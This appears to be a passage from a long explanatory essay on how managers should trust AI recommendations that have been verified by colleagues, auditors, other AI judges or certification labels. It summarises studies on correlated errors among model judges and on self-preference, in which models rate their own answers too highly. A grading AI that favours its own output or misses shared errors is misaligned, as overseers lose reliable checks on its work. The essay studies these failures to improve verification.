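The credit manager can also check recommendations himself. Suppose that reading a chain's accounts and calling its other suppliers costs $30,000 in staff time, catches 60% of errors and never flags a correct recommendation.

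If nobody else has checked the recommendations, the manager's own check is barely worthwhile. He gives credit to all of the good customers (85% of recommendations) and to the 40% of bad customers that his check misses (6% of recommendations), so the average result is $85,000 − $54,000 = $31,000 per recommendation. After paying $30,000 for the check, he is left with $1,000, which is slightly better than refusing everyone.

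A recommendation that the analyst has passed has only a 5.3% chance of being wrong. The manager's own check would catch 60% of these errors and save $900,000 for each one caught, or about $28,500 per check on average. The check costs $30,000, so on these numbers he should stop checking what she has passed, and he needn't be lazy or complacent to do so.

The general condition is that a manager's own check on a passed output pays only if:

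share of passed outputs that are wrong × own detection rate × loss > cost of own check

The condition assumes that the manager would otherwise act and that his check raises no false alarms. In the example, the two sides of the condition are close. If the analyst caught less than about 68% of errors instead of 70%, the manager should keep checking.

Now suppose she catches only 50% of the wrong recommendations, but he still believes she catches 70% and stops doing his own check. The wrong recommendations he acts on then make up 7.5% of the total, up from 6% when he relied on his own check alone.

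| | Wrong recommendations acted on | Average result per recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Own check alone | 6.0% | $1,000 |
| Analyst alone, catching 70% | 4.5% | $40,250 |
| Analyst catching 70%, then own check | 1.8% | $38,975 |
| Analyst alone, catching 50% | 7.5% | $13,250 |
| Analyst catching 50%, then own check | 3.0% | $27,275 |

The results include the cost of the manager's own check but not the analyst's fee. In the rows with two checks, his chance of catching an error is assumed not to depend on whether the analyst caught it. His mistaken belief costs about $14,000 per recommendation, which is the difference between the last two rows.

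If an external check replaces a manager's own, the company acts on more errors whenever the external check catches a smaller share than he did. If he only checks less, so that his detection rate falls from *m* to *m′*, errors increase if (1 − *d*)(1 − *m′*) > 1 − *m*, where *d* is the external check's detection rate. For example, if he used to catch 60% of errors and an external analyst catches 50%, his rate would have to fall below 20% before the company acted on more errors than it did without her. If she catches 70%, errors can't increase even if he stops checking.

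The table also shows that the company can earn more despite making more errors. With the weaker analyst alone, it acts on more bad recommendations than when the manager checked them himself, but it earns more before her fee because it saves $30,000 of his team's time. Whether the manager should welcome that depends on who pays for the time and who bears the losses.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies what happens when a worker decides whether to check AI output but the employer usually has more at stake in the outcome. The worker can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI and check the result, or hand it over without checking. The net benefit of checking is again the share of AI outputs that are wrong, times the value of correcting one, times the detection rate, minus the effort of checking. The worker judges that value and effort by what they mean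 for him. Workers who are bad at spotting errors may then produce worse results with AI than without it, even when they choose sensibly and there is no automation bias or time pressure.

In their model, a small difference in a worker's ability to verify can switch him from one way of working to another. A more capable AI can also lower the quality of work by people who verify badly, because it makes them more likely to stop doing the task by hand. Overestimating the AI's accuracy makes both over-delegation and this loss of quality more common. A manager who thinks a passed audit proves more than it does would be making this kind of mistake.

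### Two checks that miss the same errors

The analyst misses 30% of errors and the manager misses 40%. If their misses are independent, 12% of errors get past both of them (0.3 × 0.4), so 1.8% of all recommendations are wrong and pass both checks. A recommendation that passes both checks is then right 97.8% of the time.

If their misses overlap fully, he would miss every error that she misses. Then 4.5% of recommendations would be wrong and still pass both checks, the same share as with the analyst alone. His $30,000 check would add nothing, and a recommendation that passed both would still be right only 94.7% of the time. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems that review AI-written code: as the checkers' errors become more alike, the share that both miss approaches the share that either misses alone.

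The analyst and the manager can miss the same errors even if they have never spoken to each other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's finding that programming teams working separately still made correlated mistakes, and a model by Eckhardt and Lee that attributes this to inputs that are hard for everyone. For example, half of the bad chains might be easy to spot and half might have cleverly doctored accounts. Say the analyst misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, and the manager misses 20% and 60%. Their averages are still 30% and 40%, but both miss 2% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. That is 16% of all errors instead of 12%, so 2.4% of all recommendations are errors that get past both of them, instead of 1.8%.

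The overlap can also be smaller than chance would produce. If the analyst reads accounts well and the manager hears gossip from other suppliers, each may catch errors the other misses. Since the shares they catch, 70% and 60%, add up to more than 100%, together they could in principle catch every error. So a second checker who knows different things can be a better choice than one who catches more errors overall.

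AI checkers are likely to make overlapping errors, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models often give the same wrong answer, especially the more accurate models.

### What economists have found about paying for checks

The idea that people should check only some cases goes back at least to Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). In his model, a firm knows how its project turned out, but its investor doesn't unless somebody pays for an audit. The best contract usually resembles a bond. The firm owes a fixed amount, and an audit takes place only if it reports that it can't pay. Townsend also shows that random audits can do better still.

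Unlike the credit manager, he faces a firm that may lie and has an audit that always reveals the truth. But the credit manager can also save money by checking selectively. If a passed recommendation has a 5.3% chance of being wrong, checking it himself is worth the cost once a default would cost more than about $947,000. He should therefore keep checking the largest customers and rely on the analyst for the rest.

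Cheaper AI may make unchecked outputs more common. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work falls quickly, while the cost of verifying it rises because experts are scarce and feedback on longer tasks is slow. Some tasks are then no longer worth the cost of verifying, even though they still could be verified.

A buyer could also pay for a better model instead of more checking. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) compares a cheap model that hallucinates 20% of the time with a more expensive one that hallucinates 13% of the time. In its numerical example, the more expensive model is better for the market once about a quarter of users have a lot to lose from an error.

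More verification isn't always better for the economy either. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), firms that pay to verify the work of AI agents don't necessarily buy too little verification. If all of them verify more, production expands and wages rise, so each owner earns a lower return than expected. The case for more verification is stronger when firms share a risk of large losses, because each firm's checking then makes those losses less likely.

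Economists who study certification have also asked why buyers often learn only whether something passed. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that a certifier with no competitors may do best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimum. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) finds that simple pass-or-fail certificates are also likely to dominate when sellers choose their own test. Such certificates leave out information the manager could use. The analyst may have been sure about one chain and unsure about another, but the manager sees the same word beside both.

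Certification also affects what isn't certified. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim find that even free certification can leave a market worse off if it is inaccurate enough, because it lowers the average quality of uncertified goods and may drive out some good producers. Something similar happens on a small scale in the credit example, where 29% of the recommendations the analyst flags are right, and those chains lose their credit because of her mistake.

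### Where the calculation goes wrong

The biggest practical difficulty is that managers rarely know the detection rate. To measure it, someone has to plant errors or find out whether the outputs were correct, both those that passed and those that failed. The credit manager can't do the second, because he never learns whether the chains he refused would have paid.

He does see how many of the chains that passed later default, and this is all he needs to decide whether to act on a pass. But the evidence builds up slowly. After 100 passed recommendations, he should expect about five defaults if the analyst catches 70% of errors and eight or nine if she catches 50%. Either rate could easily produce six or seven defaults.

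Huang and colleagues show how thin the evidence can be. To illustrate their model, they took one clinician's diagnoses of 38 patients. The AI alone was right for 36.8% of them and the clinician using the AI for 39.5%, from which they infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. On 38 patients, the difference between those two percentages is a single patient. (The clinician working alone did better than either, at 44.7%.)

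A single detection rate can also hide large differences between kinds of error. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well AI models find flaws planted in written reasoning. Depending on the model, they caught 70–94% of contradictions but only 30–68% of omissions, which people also found hardest to notice. An analyst who is good at spotting accounts that don't add up may be much worse at noticing a missing loan.

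The detection rate may also fall as the AI improves. *Variation in Verification* (2025) finds that AI checkers have more trouble catching errors by stronger models, because those models' wrong answers are well organised and consistent, while weaker models' answers often contain contradictions. Suppose a new version of the credit tool is right 90% of the time instead of 85%, but the analyst now catches only half of its errors. An answer that passes the check is then 94.5% likely to be right, slightly less than before the upgrade.

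The share of AI outputs that are right can change while the check stays the same. If a recession cuts that share from 85% to 70%, an output that passes has only an 88% chance of being right, and a manager who keeps giving credit whenever an output passes loses an average of $14,500 per recommendation. A review of the analyst's work would find nothing wrong, because she is as good as before.

The threshold can mislead if acting on the output changes whether it was right. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that the usual formula counts outcomes twice when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent. Something similar could happen with credit. A struggling restaurant chain may survive if it gets credit and fail if it doesn't, so whether it would pay depends on the lending decision, and the analyst has no fixed answer to check.

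Finally, the formula assumes that the validator's error rates are fixed, but real validators have interests of their own. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research on certification, mentions vehicle inspectors who may pass cars that fail emissions tests, because a reputation for easy passes brings in customers. If, to keep her contract, the analyst passed every recommendation, a pass would leave the probability at 85%, and the manager would lose an average of $50,000 each time he acted on a recommendation she had passed.

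## What managers do when a person or another AI has verified the recommendation

The credit manager knew how many errors the analyst caught, so he could work out how much to trust a recommendation the analyst had passed. Most managers are told only that somebody has checked the output, and they have to decide how much weight to give the check.

### A colleague's check

The most direct test comes from Zysk and colleagues, who asked 181 people to imagine that they were team leads filling a vacancy. Participants read a job profile and three applications, one at a time. They rated how well each applicant fitted the job, saw a recommendation from an AI system called TalentMatchPro, and then rated the applicant again. The system didn't exist, and the researchers had scripted its recommendations in advance. They divided participants at random into four groups, which differed in what they heard about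 the system or could do with it:

| | People | Average weight of advice | Difference from AI alone | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommendation alone | 46 | 0.06 | | |
| Participant could set the AI's priorities | 44 | 0.30 | 0.24 | .023 |
| Recommendation came from a colleague who had used the AI | 47 | 0.25 | 0.19 | .068 |
| Experienced colleague had verified the AI's recommendation | 44 | 0.33 | 0.27 | .011 |

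People who saw only the AI's recommendation moved 6% of the way towards it, whereas those who believed a colleague had verified it moved a third of the way. If we read these shifts as beliefs about precision, the first group considered the AI about a sixteenth as precise as themselves, and the second considered it half as precise. Because the researchers made four comparisons, they lowered the usual p-value threshold of .05 to .0125, and only the verified group had a p-value below that. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups didn't really differ.

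People who could set the AI's priorities had a weight of 0.30, almost the same as the verified group, even though their settings changed nothing in the recommendations. The researchers found no significant difference between them and the two groups that heard about a colleague (p = .904). Perhaps people follow an AI more whenever somebody seems to control it, and a colleague's check is one way to give that impression.

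The low baseline is also a little suspicious. In the group that saw only the AI's recommendation, the weights averaged 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.64. If they had all been between 0 and 1, the standard deviation could not have been more than about 0.24, so some people must have moved away from the advice or overshot it. One participant whose first ratings were close to the advice could have had an average weight of −3, which would have lowered the group's average by about 0.07. The researchers don't report trimming extreme values. The statistics they print for the overall comparison (p = .041) also correspond to 187 people, not 181, though this may only be a slip.

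The participants were 30 years old on average. The paper gives their education but not their jobs, so we don't know how many had ever hired anyone. They saw three recommendations, too few to learn whether a system is any good. They were told that the colleague was experienced, but not what he had looked at or how often he rejected a recommendation. Without that information, they couldn't have worked out how far to move toward the recommendation, and a third of the way could have been too much or too little.

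The experiment's main limitation is that nobody established which applicant was best. It is reasonable evidence that people rely on AI more when they hear that a colleague has checked it, but it doesn't show whether they are wiser about when to rely on it.

### Auditors who use AI

Experienced managers have taken part in experiments involving external auditors, though the roles are different. The auditor disputes a figure the company has already produced, using evidence that may come from AI, and the manager must decide how much to concede.

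In *How do financial executives respond to the use of artificial intelligence* (2024), Estep, Griffith and MacKenzie gave financial executives a case about a fictitious company whose auditors thought its patent was worth less than the company claimed. According to Wisconsin School of Business' *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data* (2026), 115 executives took part, and 62% were chief executives, chief financial officers or controllers. The researchers randomly varied whether the company and the auditors each used human specialists or AI to value the patent. They measured how far each executive moved the value towards the auditors' figure, which is close to a weight of advice.

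The auditors' use of AI affected executives' adjustments only when the company used AI too. In that case, executives moved nearly 20% closer to the auditors' figure if it came from AI than if it came from people, a difference of $1,045,391 in the value of the patent. If the company relied on human specialists, the source of the auditors' figure had no effect on the adjustment. Goizueta Business School, where Estep works, reports that the executives who made larger adjustments did so because they thought the auditors' figure was more accurate. Estep suggests that a company's use of AI signals to its managers that using AI is acceptable.

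The executives seem to have treated familiarity with AI as evidence of accuracy. That is understandable, but it isn't a very good reason to think the auditors are right, because managers can learn little from their company's own AI about whether a different system at the audit firm can value patents. The executives weren't simply choosing the answer that suited them, though, since the adjustment made the company's results look worse.

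The executives in Estep and colleagues' accompanying survey weren't averse to AI, but were unsure how their auditors' use of it would benefit their companies. Finance leaders still seem divided. Bloomberg Law's *Finance Executives Set High Bar as Outside Auditors Turn to AI* (2026) describes a survey about audits of 2024 accounts, in which half of the finance leaders surveyed said AI had improved the quality of their latest audit.

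Managers' expectations of the auditor's findings also seem to matter. Godewatta, Phang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Audit Evidence on Auditor-Client Negotiations*, recruited 100 executives from listed US companies to play the chief financial officer of a company with another disputed patent. The auditor always proposed cutting the patent's value by $8 million. Earlier conversations had led half of the executives to expect a cut of $7–9 million and the other half to expect $3–5 million. The auditor's email gave everyone the same reasons and differed only in whether it named the audit firm's valuation specialists or its AI system as the source. Before meeting the auditor, the executives wrote down the cut they hoped to agree on and the largest they would accept.

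| | AI evidence: hoped for | AI evidence: would accept | Human evidence: hoped for | Human evidence: would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million was within the expected range | $6.1m | $6.7m | $4.5m | $5.8m |
| $8 million was more than expected | $4.5m | $5.2m | $5.2m | $6.0m |

Executives who had expected a cut of this size conceded more to the AI than to the human specialists, while those who hadn't expected it conceded less to the AI. The executives who hadn't expected the cut also rated the AI-backed adjustment less trustworthy, objective and accurate, giving it an average of 6.0 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for the specialists. One wrote that "AI valuation is not a proven method". When the cut was in the expected range, executives rated the two sources nearly the same.

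The overall pattern is statistically solid, but the lower half of the table is weaker than the upper half. Godewatta and colleagues used one-tailed tests for these comparisons, which count only differences in the predicted direction. With two-tailed tests, the only difference still significant would be in the largest cut that executives who were surprised were willing to accept. Afterwards, 27 of the 100 executives couldn't correctly say whether the evidence had come from AI, although leaving them out gave similar results. This is a working paper with 21 to 30 people in each group, so it needs replicating.

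Some of the executives' scepticism is defensible, because a surprising answer is a reason to doubt its source, especially one with no track record. But if managers accept an AI's audit evidence only when it matches their expectations, they will ignore it in the cases where it could correct them.

The amounts also partly reflect bargaining. A cut of $8 million would have lowered the company's net income by about 14%, and an executive who fully believed the auditor's email might still have hoped to settle for less. All the executives in both experiments faced an external auditor, so neither experiment measured how much they would have changed the figure without one. The researchers also didn't know what the patents were really worth.

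Auditors may also weaken an AI's warning before it reaches the manager, because they have their own doubts about AI. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) found in *Man Versus Machine* that auditors proposed smaller adjustments when the evidence against a company's estimate came from an AI system than when it came from a human specialist. Moone (2026), in *Study*, an article for the University of Illinois' business school, describes later experiments with experienced auditors at firms in the Netherlands. Auditors who had just written about their weakest professional skill heavily discounted sound advice that drew on AI, more than those who had written about their strongest skill. The advice was equally good in both cases, so what an auditor tells a manager may depend partly on how threatened the auditor feels by AI.

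### How one AI checks another

Companies that can't afford an auditor for every output can have another AI check it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, describe a fairly thorough version that they built at Google DeepMind to fact-check sentences written by the company's Gemini models. The checker works in five steps:

1. It splits a sentence into separate factual claims.
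2. It searches the web for evidence on each claim.
3. It selects useful quotations from what it finds.
4. It writes out its reasoning about each claim.
5. It rates each claim and then the whole sentence.

The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured confidence as the share of runs that gave this verdict, so a sentence with 48 matching verdicts scored much higher than one with 27.

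The AI was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences that high-quality human raters had already labelled, compared with 75.1% for people recruited online. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the people was right 71.3% of the time. Giving these sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

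This suggests letting an AI check everything and using people's time for the cases where its runs disagree. The approach should work best for facts that anyone can look up, since no web page can confirm a forecast for next week. A checker can also repeat the same wrong answer 50 times in a row. And if most sentences are true, it can have high overall accuracy while missing many of the false ones.

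Many AI checks are simpler than this. A second language model, which researchers call a judge, scores an answer, compares it with another answer or marks it against a list of criteria. If the judge doesn't consult outside evidence, it may repeat the first model's mistakes.

### Errors that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking among the wrong answers at random would have produced agreement a third of the time. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade other models, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from the same company, because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it had made the same ones. It also marked better models' correct answers as wrong on questions it had got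 wrong itself.

The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 real résumés fitted 30 real job descriptions. They then simulated companies that each used a randomly chosen model to select the top quarter of applicants for the same job for interviews. With 20 companies, around 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were surely unsuitable, so not all of the agreement was error. Still, a hiring manager who asks a second AI about a rejected applicant shouldn't expect a very independent opinion.

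In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models on pairs of answers, one of which was known to be better. Three strong models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) each picked the better answer 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means the errors were unrelated and 1 means the models always failed together.

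Suppose someone uses one of these models to check another, and each is wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.6% of cases, but with a correlation of 0.56 it is about 4.8%. The second model would therefore miss about 60% of the first model's errors, even though a supplier could truthfully advertise it as 92% accurate. When the two models agree, the chance that they are right is about 95%, compared with 92% for one model alone. With unrelated errors, it would be over 99%.

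Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a group is worth with the formula

effective number of judges = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*]

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation between their errors. The three strong models are worth about 1.4 independent judges. A group of ten weaker judges, made up of five small models that each worked from two different prompts, had a correlation of 0.21 and was worth about 3.5. The formula measures how much independent information the votes contain, though, and can't predict how often the majority will be right.

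Strong models from different providers shared their errors about as much as Gemini models did with one another. Errors were much less correlated between strong and weak models, averaging 0.07, but independent judges are useful only if they are also reasonably accurate. Adding five small models to six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the majority vote's accuracy from 90% to 91.5%, but the three strong models from different providers reached 93.3% on their own.

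The results were worse on a second dataset, where the models judged which answer in each pair was safer. The three strong models averaged 71% accuracy, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time. A manager who used the vote would have done slightly worse, on average, than one who asked a single model, although with 300 pairs the difference could be chance.

A different type of AI may not be independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two models designed to make decisions. The language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one of these, Jev, even when they could spend more effort on the task. The models may all have read the criteria too literally or learned similar things in training, or the human raters may have disagreed on the difficult cases. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

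### Models that grade their own answers

The easiest way to use AI to check an AI's answer is to ask the same model again. But researchers have found that models tend to rate their own answers too highly, a bias called self-preference.

A model might give its own answers the top score because they really are the best, so *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that comparing raw scores can show self-preference where there is none. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) deals with this by comparing the score a model gives its own answer with a trusted judgement of the same answer, and counting only the difference as self-preference.

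*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did something similar with medical questions. Eight models ranked a set of eight answers that included their own. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. All eight did this, including those whose answers were among the worst, and being told which answers were theirs was not the cause.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), models still favored their own answers when grading against explicit criteria. The bias was larger for longer answers on tests of medical advice and coding, perhaps because long answers are harder to evaluate. It was also larger when a model correctly identified an answer as its own. Familiar wording didn't fully explain the bias.

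Self-preference may be partly an extreme case of shared errors. If a model learned the wrong dose for a drug in training, it may use that dose both when it writes an answer and when it grades that answer. So a manager who asks a chatbot whether its own answer is correct is getting a weak check. Checking with another company's model should remove the self-preference, but the two models will still share many errors.

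### What people do with an AI's check

Even an imperfect AI check could be useful if it helped people notice errors. Whether it does depends a lot on what they see.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check facts that an AI had extracted from news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer in a keyword search, and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

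The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time, and people stayed confident in their judgements with either. They judged the facts about as well with the paragraphs as people who had the full article, but with the explanations they accepted more of the AI's answers and caught fewer of the wrong ones. There were early signs that this problem was worse for complicated answers.

This was a somewhat unfair test of AI checkers because the researchers had asked the model to justify each answer, so its output was often closer to an argument for the answer than a check of it. The researchers kept the explanations that sometimes showed why a wrong answer was wrong, but people who saw explanations still caught fewer errors overall. Many commercial tools have the same weakness if they ask a model to explain its answer and present the explanation as support for it.

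Jain and colleagues got a similar result with an AI checker used to find errors. They tested ten ways of showing its work to people fact-checking the sentences where its confidence was low. When people saw its verdict, confidence and explanation, they followed its wrong verdicts too often. When they saw only the search results and quotations, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. Combining their judgements with the AI's verdicts on the remaining sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, up from 89.3% when people had no help.

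Showing people more than one answer may be another way to keep them thinking. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. The paper calls this overreliance, which seems harsh because people did no worse when the AI was wrong. But seeing two answers didn't reliably help them notice its mistakes.

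None of these experiments showed managers a recommendation marked only as verified by another AI. Zysk and colleagues include automatic verification by an outside service among the topics researchers should test next. The closest evidence comes from the people in Jain and colleagues' study who saw the AI's verdict. It suggests that such a mark would make managers follow the recommendation more often, whether or not it was right. A company that already runs an AI checker would probably do better to show managers the evidence the checker found and leave out the verdict.

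Even search results and quotations may stop helping after a while. As the people in Jain and colleagues' study got better at fact-checking, these aids no longer improved their accuracy, and the versions with the AI's opinion made it worse. A display that helps a new manager could make her judgments worse a few months later, and the company would find out only if it kept measuring how well she did without it.

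## What certificates and published accuracy figures do to trust and use

A certificate or published accuracy figure applies to a whole AI system, whereas a colleague's check applies to a single forecast. Some certificates cover only the company that supplies the system. Managers usually see these labels before they have used the system. Researchers have tested such labels mainly on members of the public. Most studies asked whether people trusted a labelled product more, and only a few looked at what people then did with the product.

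### From the audit to the label

An audit can produce a hundred pages of findings, which a label reduces to a logo and a few words, or a number. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), a paper in *Psychology & Marketing*, gives the usual reason for using labels, which is that many people can neither judge an AI system themselves nor understand an auditor's report on it. But people who can't understand the report also can't tell what the label leaves out.

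Suppose our purchasing manager is choosing between three forecasting tools, each with a truthful label:

| What the auditor tested | Wording on the label | What she might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the supplier has procedures for managing its AI | "Certified AI management" | The forecasts are accurate |
| How the supplier stores customers' data | "Trusted AI" | The tool has passed every test that matters |
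| 500 past forecasts for other wholesalers | "90% of forecasts close to actual sales" | 90% of her own forecasts will be close |

None of these inferences follows from the test. The third label is the most useful to her because it is at least about forecasts, but the other wholesalers may have steadier customers than she does.

People seem to care what a certificate covers. Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024), in *How to Certify AI*, found that for high-risk uses, people put more trust in a certificate for the AI application than in one for the supplier's development process or management system. This makes sense, because a test of the application is closest to the output. For low-risk uses, a certificate for the management system worked best. Certificates that suppliers awarded themselves made hardly any difference.

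### Whether labels raise trust

For *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski et al. (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. In the survey, labels increased people's trust in AI systems and willingness to use them, especially when the stakes were high. The interviewees thought that a label could ease worries about privacy and data security, but that worries about how well the AI performs were harder to address. A manager deciding whether to order 80 pallets worries mainly about performance.

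A year later, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) got a less encouraging result in *In seal we trust?*, a preregistered online experiment. The seals generally had no effect on trust, though trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Some of these participants may be more trusting in general, so the finding doesn't prove that a better-known issuer would have convinced the others. Participants most wanted seals to show that someone had verified the system, but these were also the seals they understood least.

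In the three studies reported in *Beyond Black Boxes*, labels raised both trust in the AI and the intention to use it. Labels that named the principles behind the certificate worked better than those that didn't. Systems without a label lost trust, which may explain part of the gap between labelled and unlabelled systems.

With most certificates, a product either has one or doesn't. *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) tested a graded label instead, modelled on the traffic-light labels that some European countries use for food. In the experiment, 100 people saw fictional smart fridges and voice assistants from fictional brands, some with a label for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness and some with none. Higher grades increased people's trust in the product, their acceptance of it, their intention to use it and how much they thought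 it was worth, but didn't change their opinion of the brand. The effects depended on how much people trusted AI in general and how much they knew about it.

Participants rated products without a label about the same as those with an intermediate grade. Pfeuffer had found the same in an earlier study of labels that covered only data security and privacy. People seem to give an unlabelled product the benefit of the doubt, and she points out that a binary certificate makes this easy. Certification is usually optional, so a product without a certificate may have failed the test or never been tested.

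What a missing certificate should tell a manager depends on how many suppliers have applied. Suppose that half of the forecasting tools on sale are good. In an established scheme, 80% of the good tools and 10% of the bad ones have the certificate. In a new scheme, few suppliers have applied, and the shares are 8% and 1%. (These figures are invented.)

| | Chance that a certified tool is good | Chance that an uncertified tool is good |
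|---|---|---|
| Established scheme | 89% | 18% |
| New scheme | 89% | 48% |

In both schemes, a good tool is eight times as likely as a bad one to have the certificate, so the certificate is equally good evidence of quality in each. A missing certificate is strong evidence of a bad tool in the established scheme but almost no evidence in the new one. Rating unlabelled products as average, as Pfeuffer's participants did, would be about right while a scheme is new but far too generous once most good suppliers have joined. A graded label reduces this problem if suppliers of bad products are required to display their low grades, because they won't do so voluntarily.

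### Why the results differ

Who issued the certificate probably explains some of the disagreement. In the credit example, a pass was informative because wrong recommendations were much less likely to pass than right ones. People who have never heard of an issuer, or who suspect it of certifying anyone who pays, have no reason to assume this about its seal. They can reasonably ignore it, which may partly explain the null result in Wischnewski and colleagues' experiment.

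A label that names the principles an AI has met is also more useful to readers than a bare seal. Lins and Sunyaev (2023), in *Advancing the presentation of IS certifications*, report that research on certificates for ordinary information systems has been inconsistent too. Earlier studies attributed this partly to users not understanding the certificates because suppliers had presented them badly. If so, a null result may show only that the label was unclear. Clearer labels wouldn't necessarily raise trust, though. A manager who learned that "Trusted AI" referred to data storage might justifiably trust the forecasts less.

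The experiments also didn't measure actual use. Scharowski et al. measured trust and willingness to use an AI, and Pfeuffer's participants couldn't have used her products because they didn't exist. Participants risked nothing by telling a researcher that a certified fridge seemed trustworthy, whereas a manager who adopts a forecasting tool has to pay for it, change how her team works and answer for empty shelves. Certification may therefore change her intention to use a tool more easily than it changes the orders she places.

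Participants in a labelling experiment are likely to pay more attention to labels than a busy manager would. Pfeuffer's participants saw products with different grades, which made the grades hard to miss. A manager may see one seal at the bottom of a supplier's website, among customer logos. But if her purchasing department refuses to buy anything without the seal, it affects her decision whether or not she notices it.

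### When a certified system makes mistakes

Wischnewski and three colleagues published a larger experiment in 2026 in which people used the AI after seeing whether it had a certificate. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, an AI consultancy's summary of their paper, reports that 644 people took part online. They used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The researchers compared certified with uncertified systems and reliable with unreliable ones, and measured people's attitudes before and after use:

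| Before use | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust | 3.53 | 3.19 |
| Average vigilance | 3.67 | 3.87 |

The certificate raised trust by about a third of a point and lowered vigilance, meaning how alert people are to possible mistakes by the AI, by a fifth of a point. OwnYourAI describes the rise in trust as a 10.65% increase, but percentages mean little on a questionnaire scale because the zero point is arbitrary. Both changes were modest and occurred before anyone had seen the system do anything.

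After people had used the system, the certificate no longer had a direct effect on trust or vigilance. The system's reliability during use was the strongest predictor of both. People sensibly relied on the certificate when they had no other evidence, then on their experience of the system once they had used it.

When a system performed badly, however, people who had seen a certificate were more disappointed than those who hadn't, and more disappointed people tended to trust the system less. The certificate plausibly lowered trust indirectly, by raising expectations that the system then failed to meet. The evidence for this is weaker than for the comparison made before people used the system, because the researchers could decide who saw a certificate but not who felt disappointed, and people who are easily disappointed may also lose trust quickly.

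A supplier with a poor product could still profit from a certificate, because the certificate raises trust while the customer is deciding whether to buy, before the product disappoints. That delay may be longer in a company than in an experiment, where a participant can see several errors within minutes. Our purchasing manager sees only one forecast for bottled water a week, and some of the mistakes are never discovered. She might keep trusting a certified tool for months because of its certificate.

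According to OwnYourAI, certification helped people rely on the AI appropriately, particularly when the system was unreliable, because they followed its correct advice more often. The measure, relative AI reliance, is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their initial answer is wrong and the AI's is right. A rise means less underreliance.

A separate measure, relative self-reliance, covers the opposite situation, in which the person starts with the right answer and the AI is wrong. It is the share of those cases in which the person sticks with her own answer, so a fall means more overreliance. OwnYourAI gives no result for it. The two have to be read together, as an invented example with 100 cases of each kind shows:

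| | Switched to the AI when it was right | Switched to the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Certificate makes people better judges | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Certificate makes people more compliant | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

Relative AI reliance rises from 40% to 50% in both the middle and bottom rows. In the middle row, people give ten more right answers than they did without the certificate. In the bottom row, they gain ten right answers but lose ten others, so their total doesn't change. An unreliable system gives wrong advice more often, so the same increase in compliance could easily leave people worse off.

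OwnYourAI recommends using certificates to guide reliance in high-stakes work, but its reported result is not enough to support that. The result shows that a certificate can stop people from dismissing an unreliable system's good advice. This is a benefit, but a company would also need to know how much of the system's bad advice people accepted.

A certifier could test people and the AI together. In interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 members of the public, summarised by OwnYourAI, the experts wanted certificates for AI that helps with medical decisions to cover the performance of the whole human-AI team. Both groups thought high-risk systems needed testing in real conditions and frequent rechecking. Joint testing would also suit a forecasting tool, since a company ultimately cares about the orders its managers place.

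### Choosing between good and bad systems

Erlei and colleagues' simulated market, used earlier to illustrate Bayes' rule, avoids several of these problems. Participants made real choices, and the researchers could compare them with the best ones.

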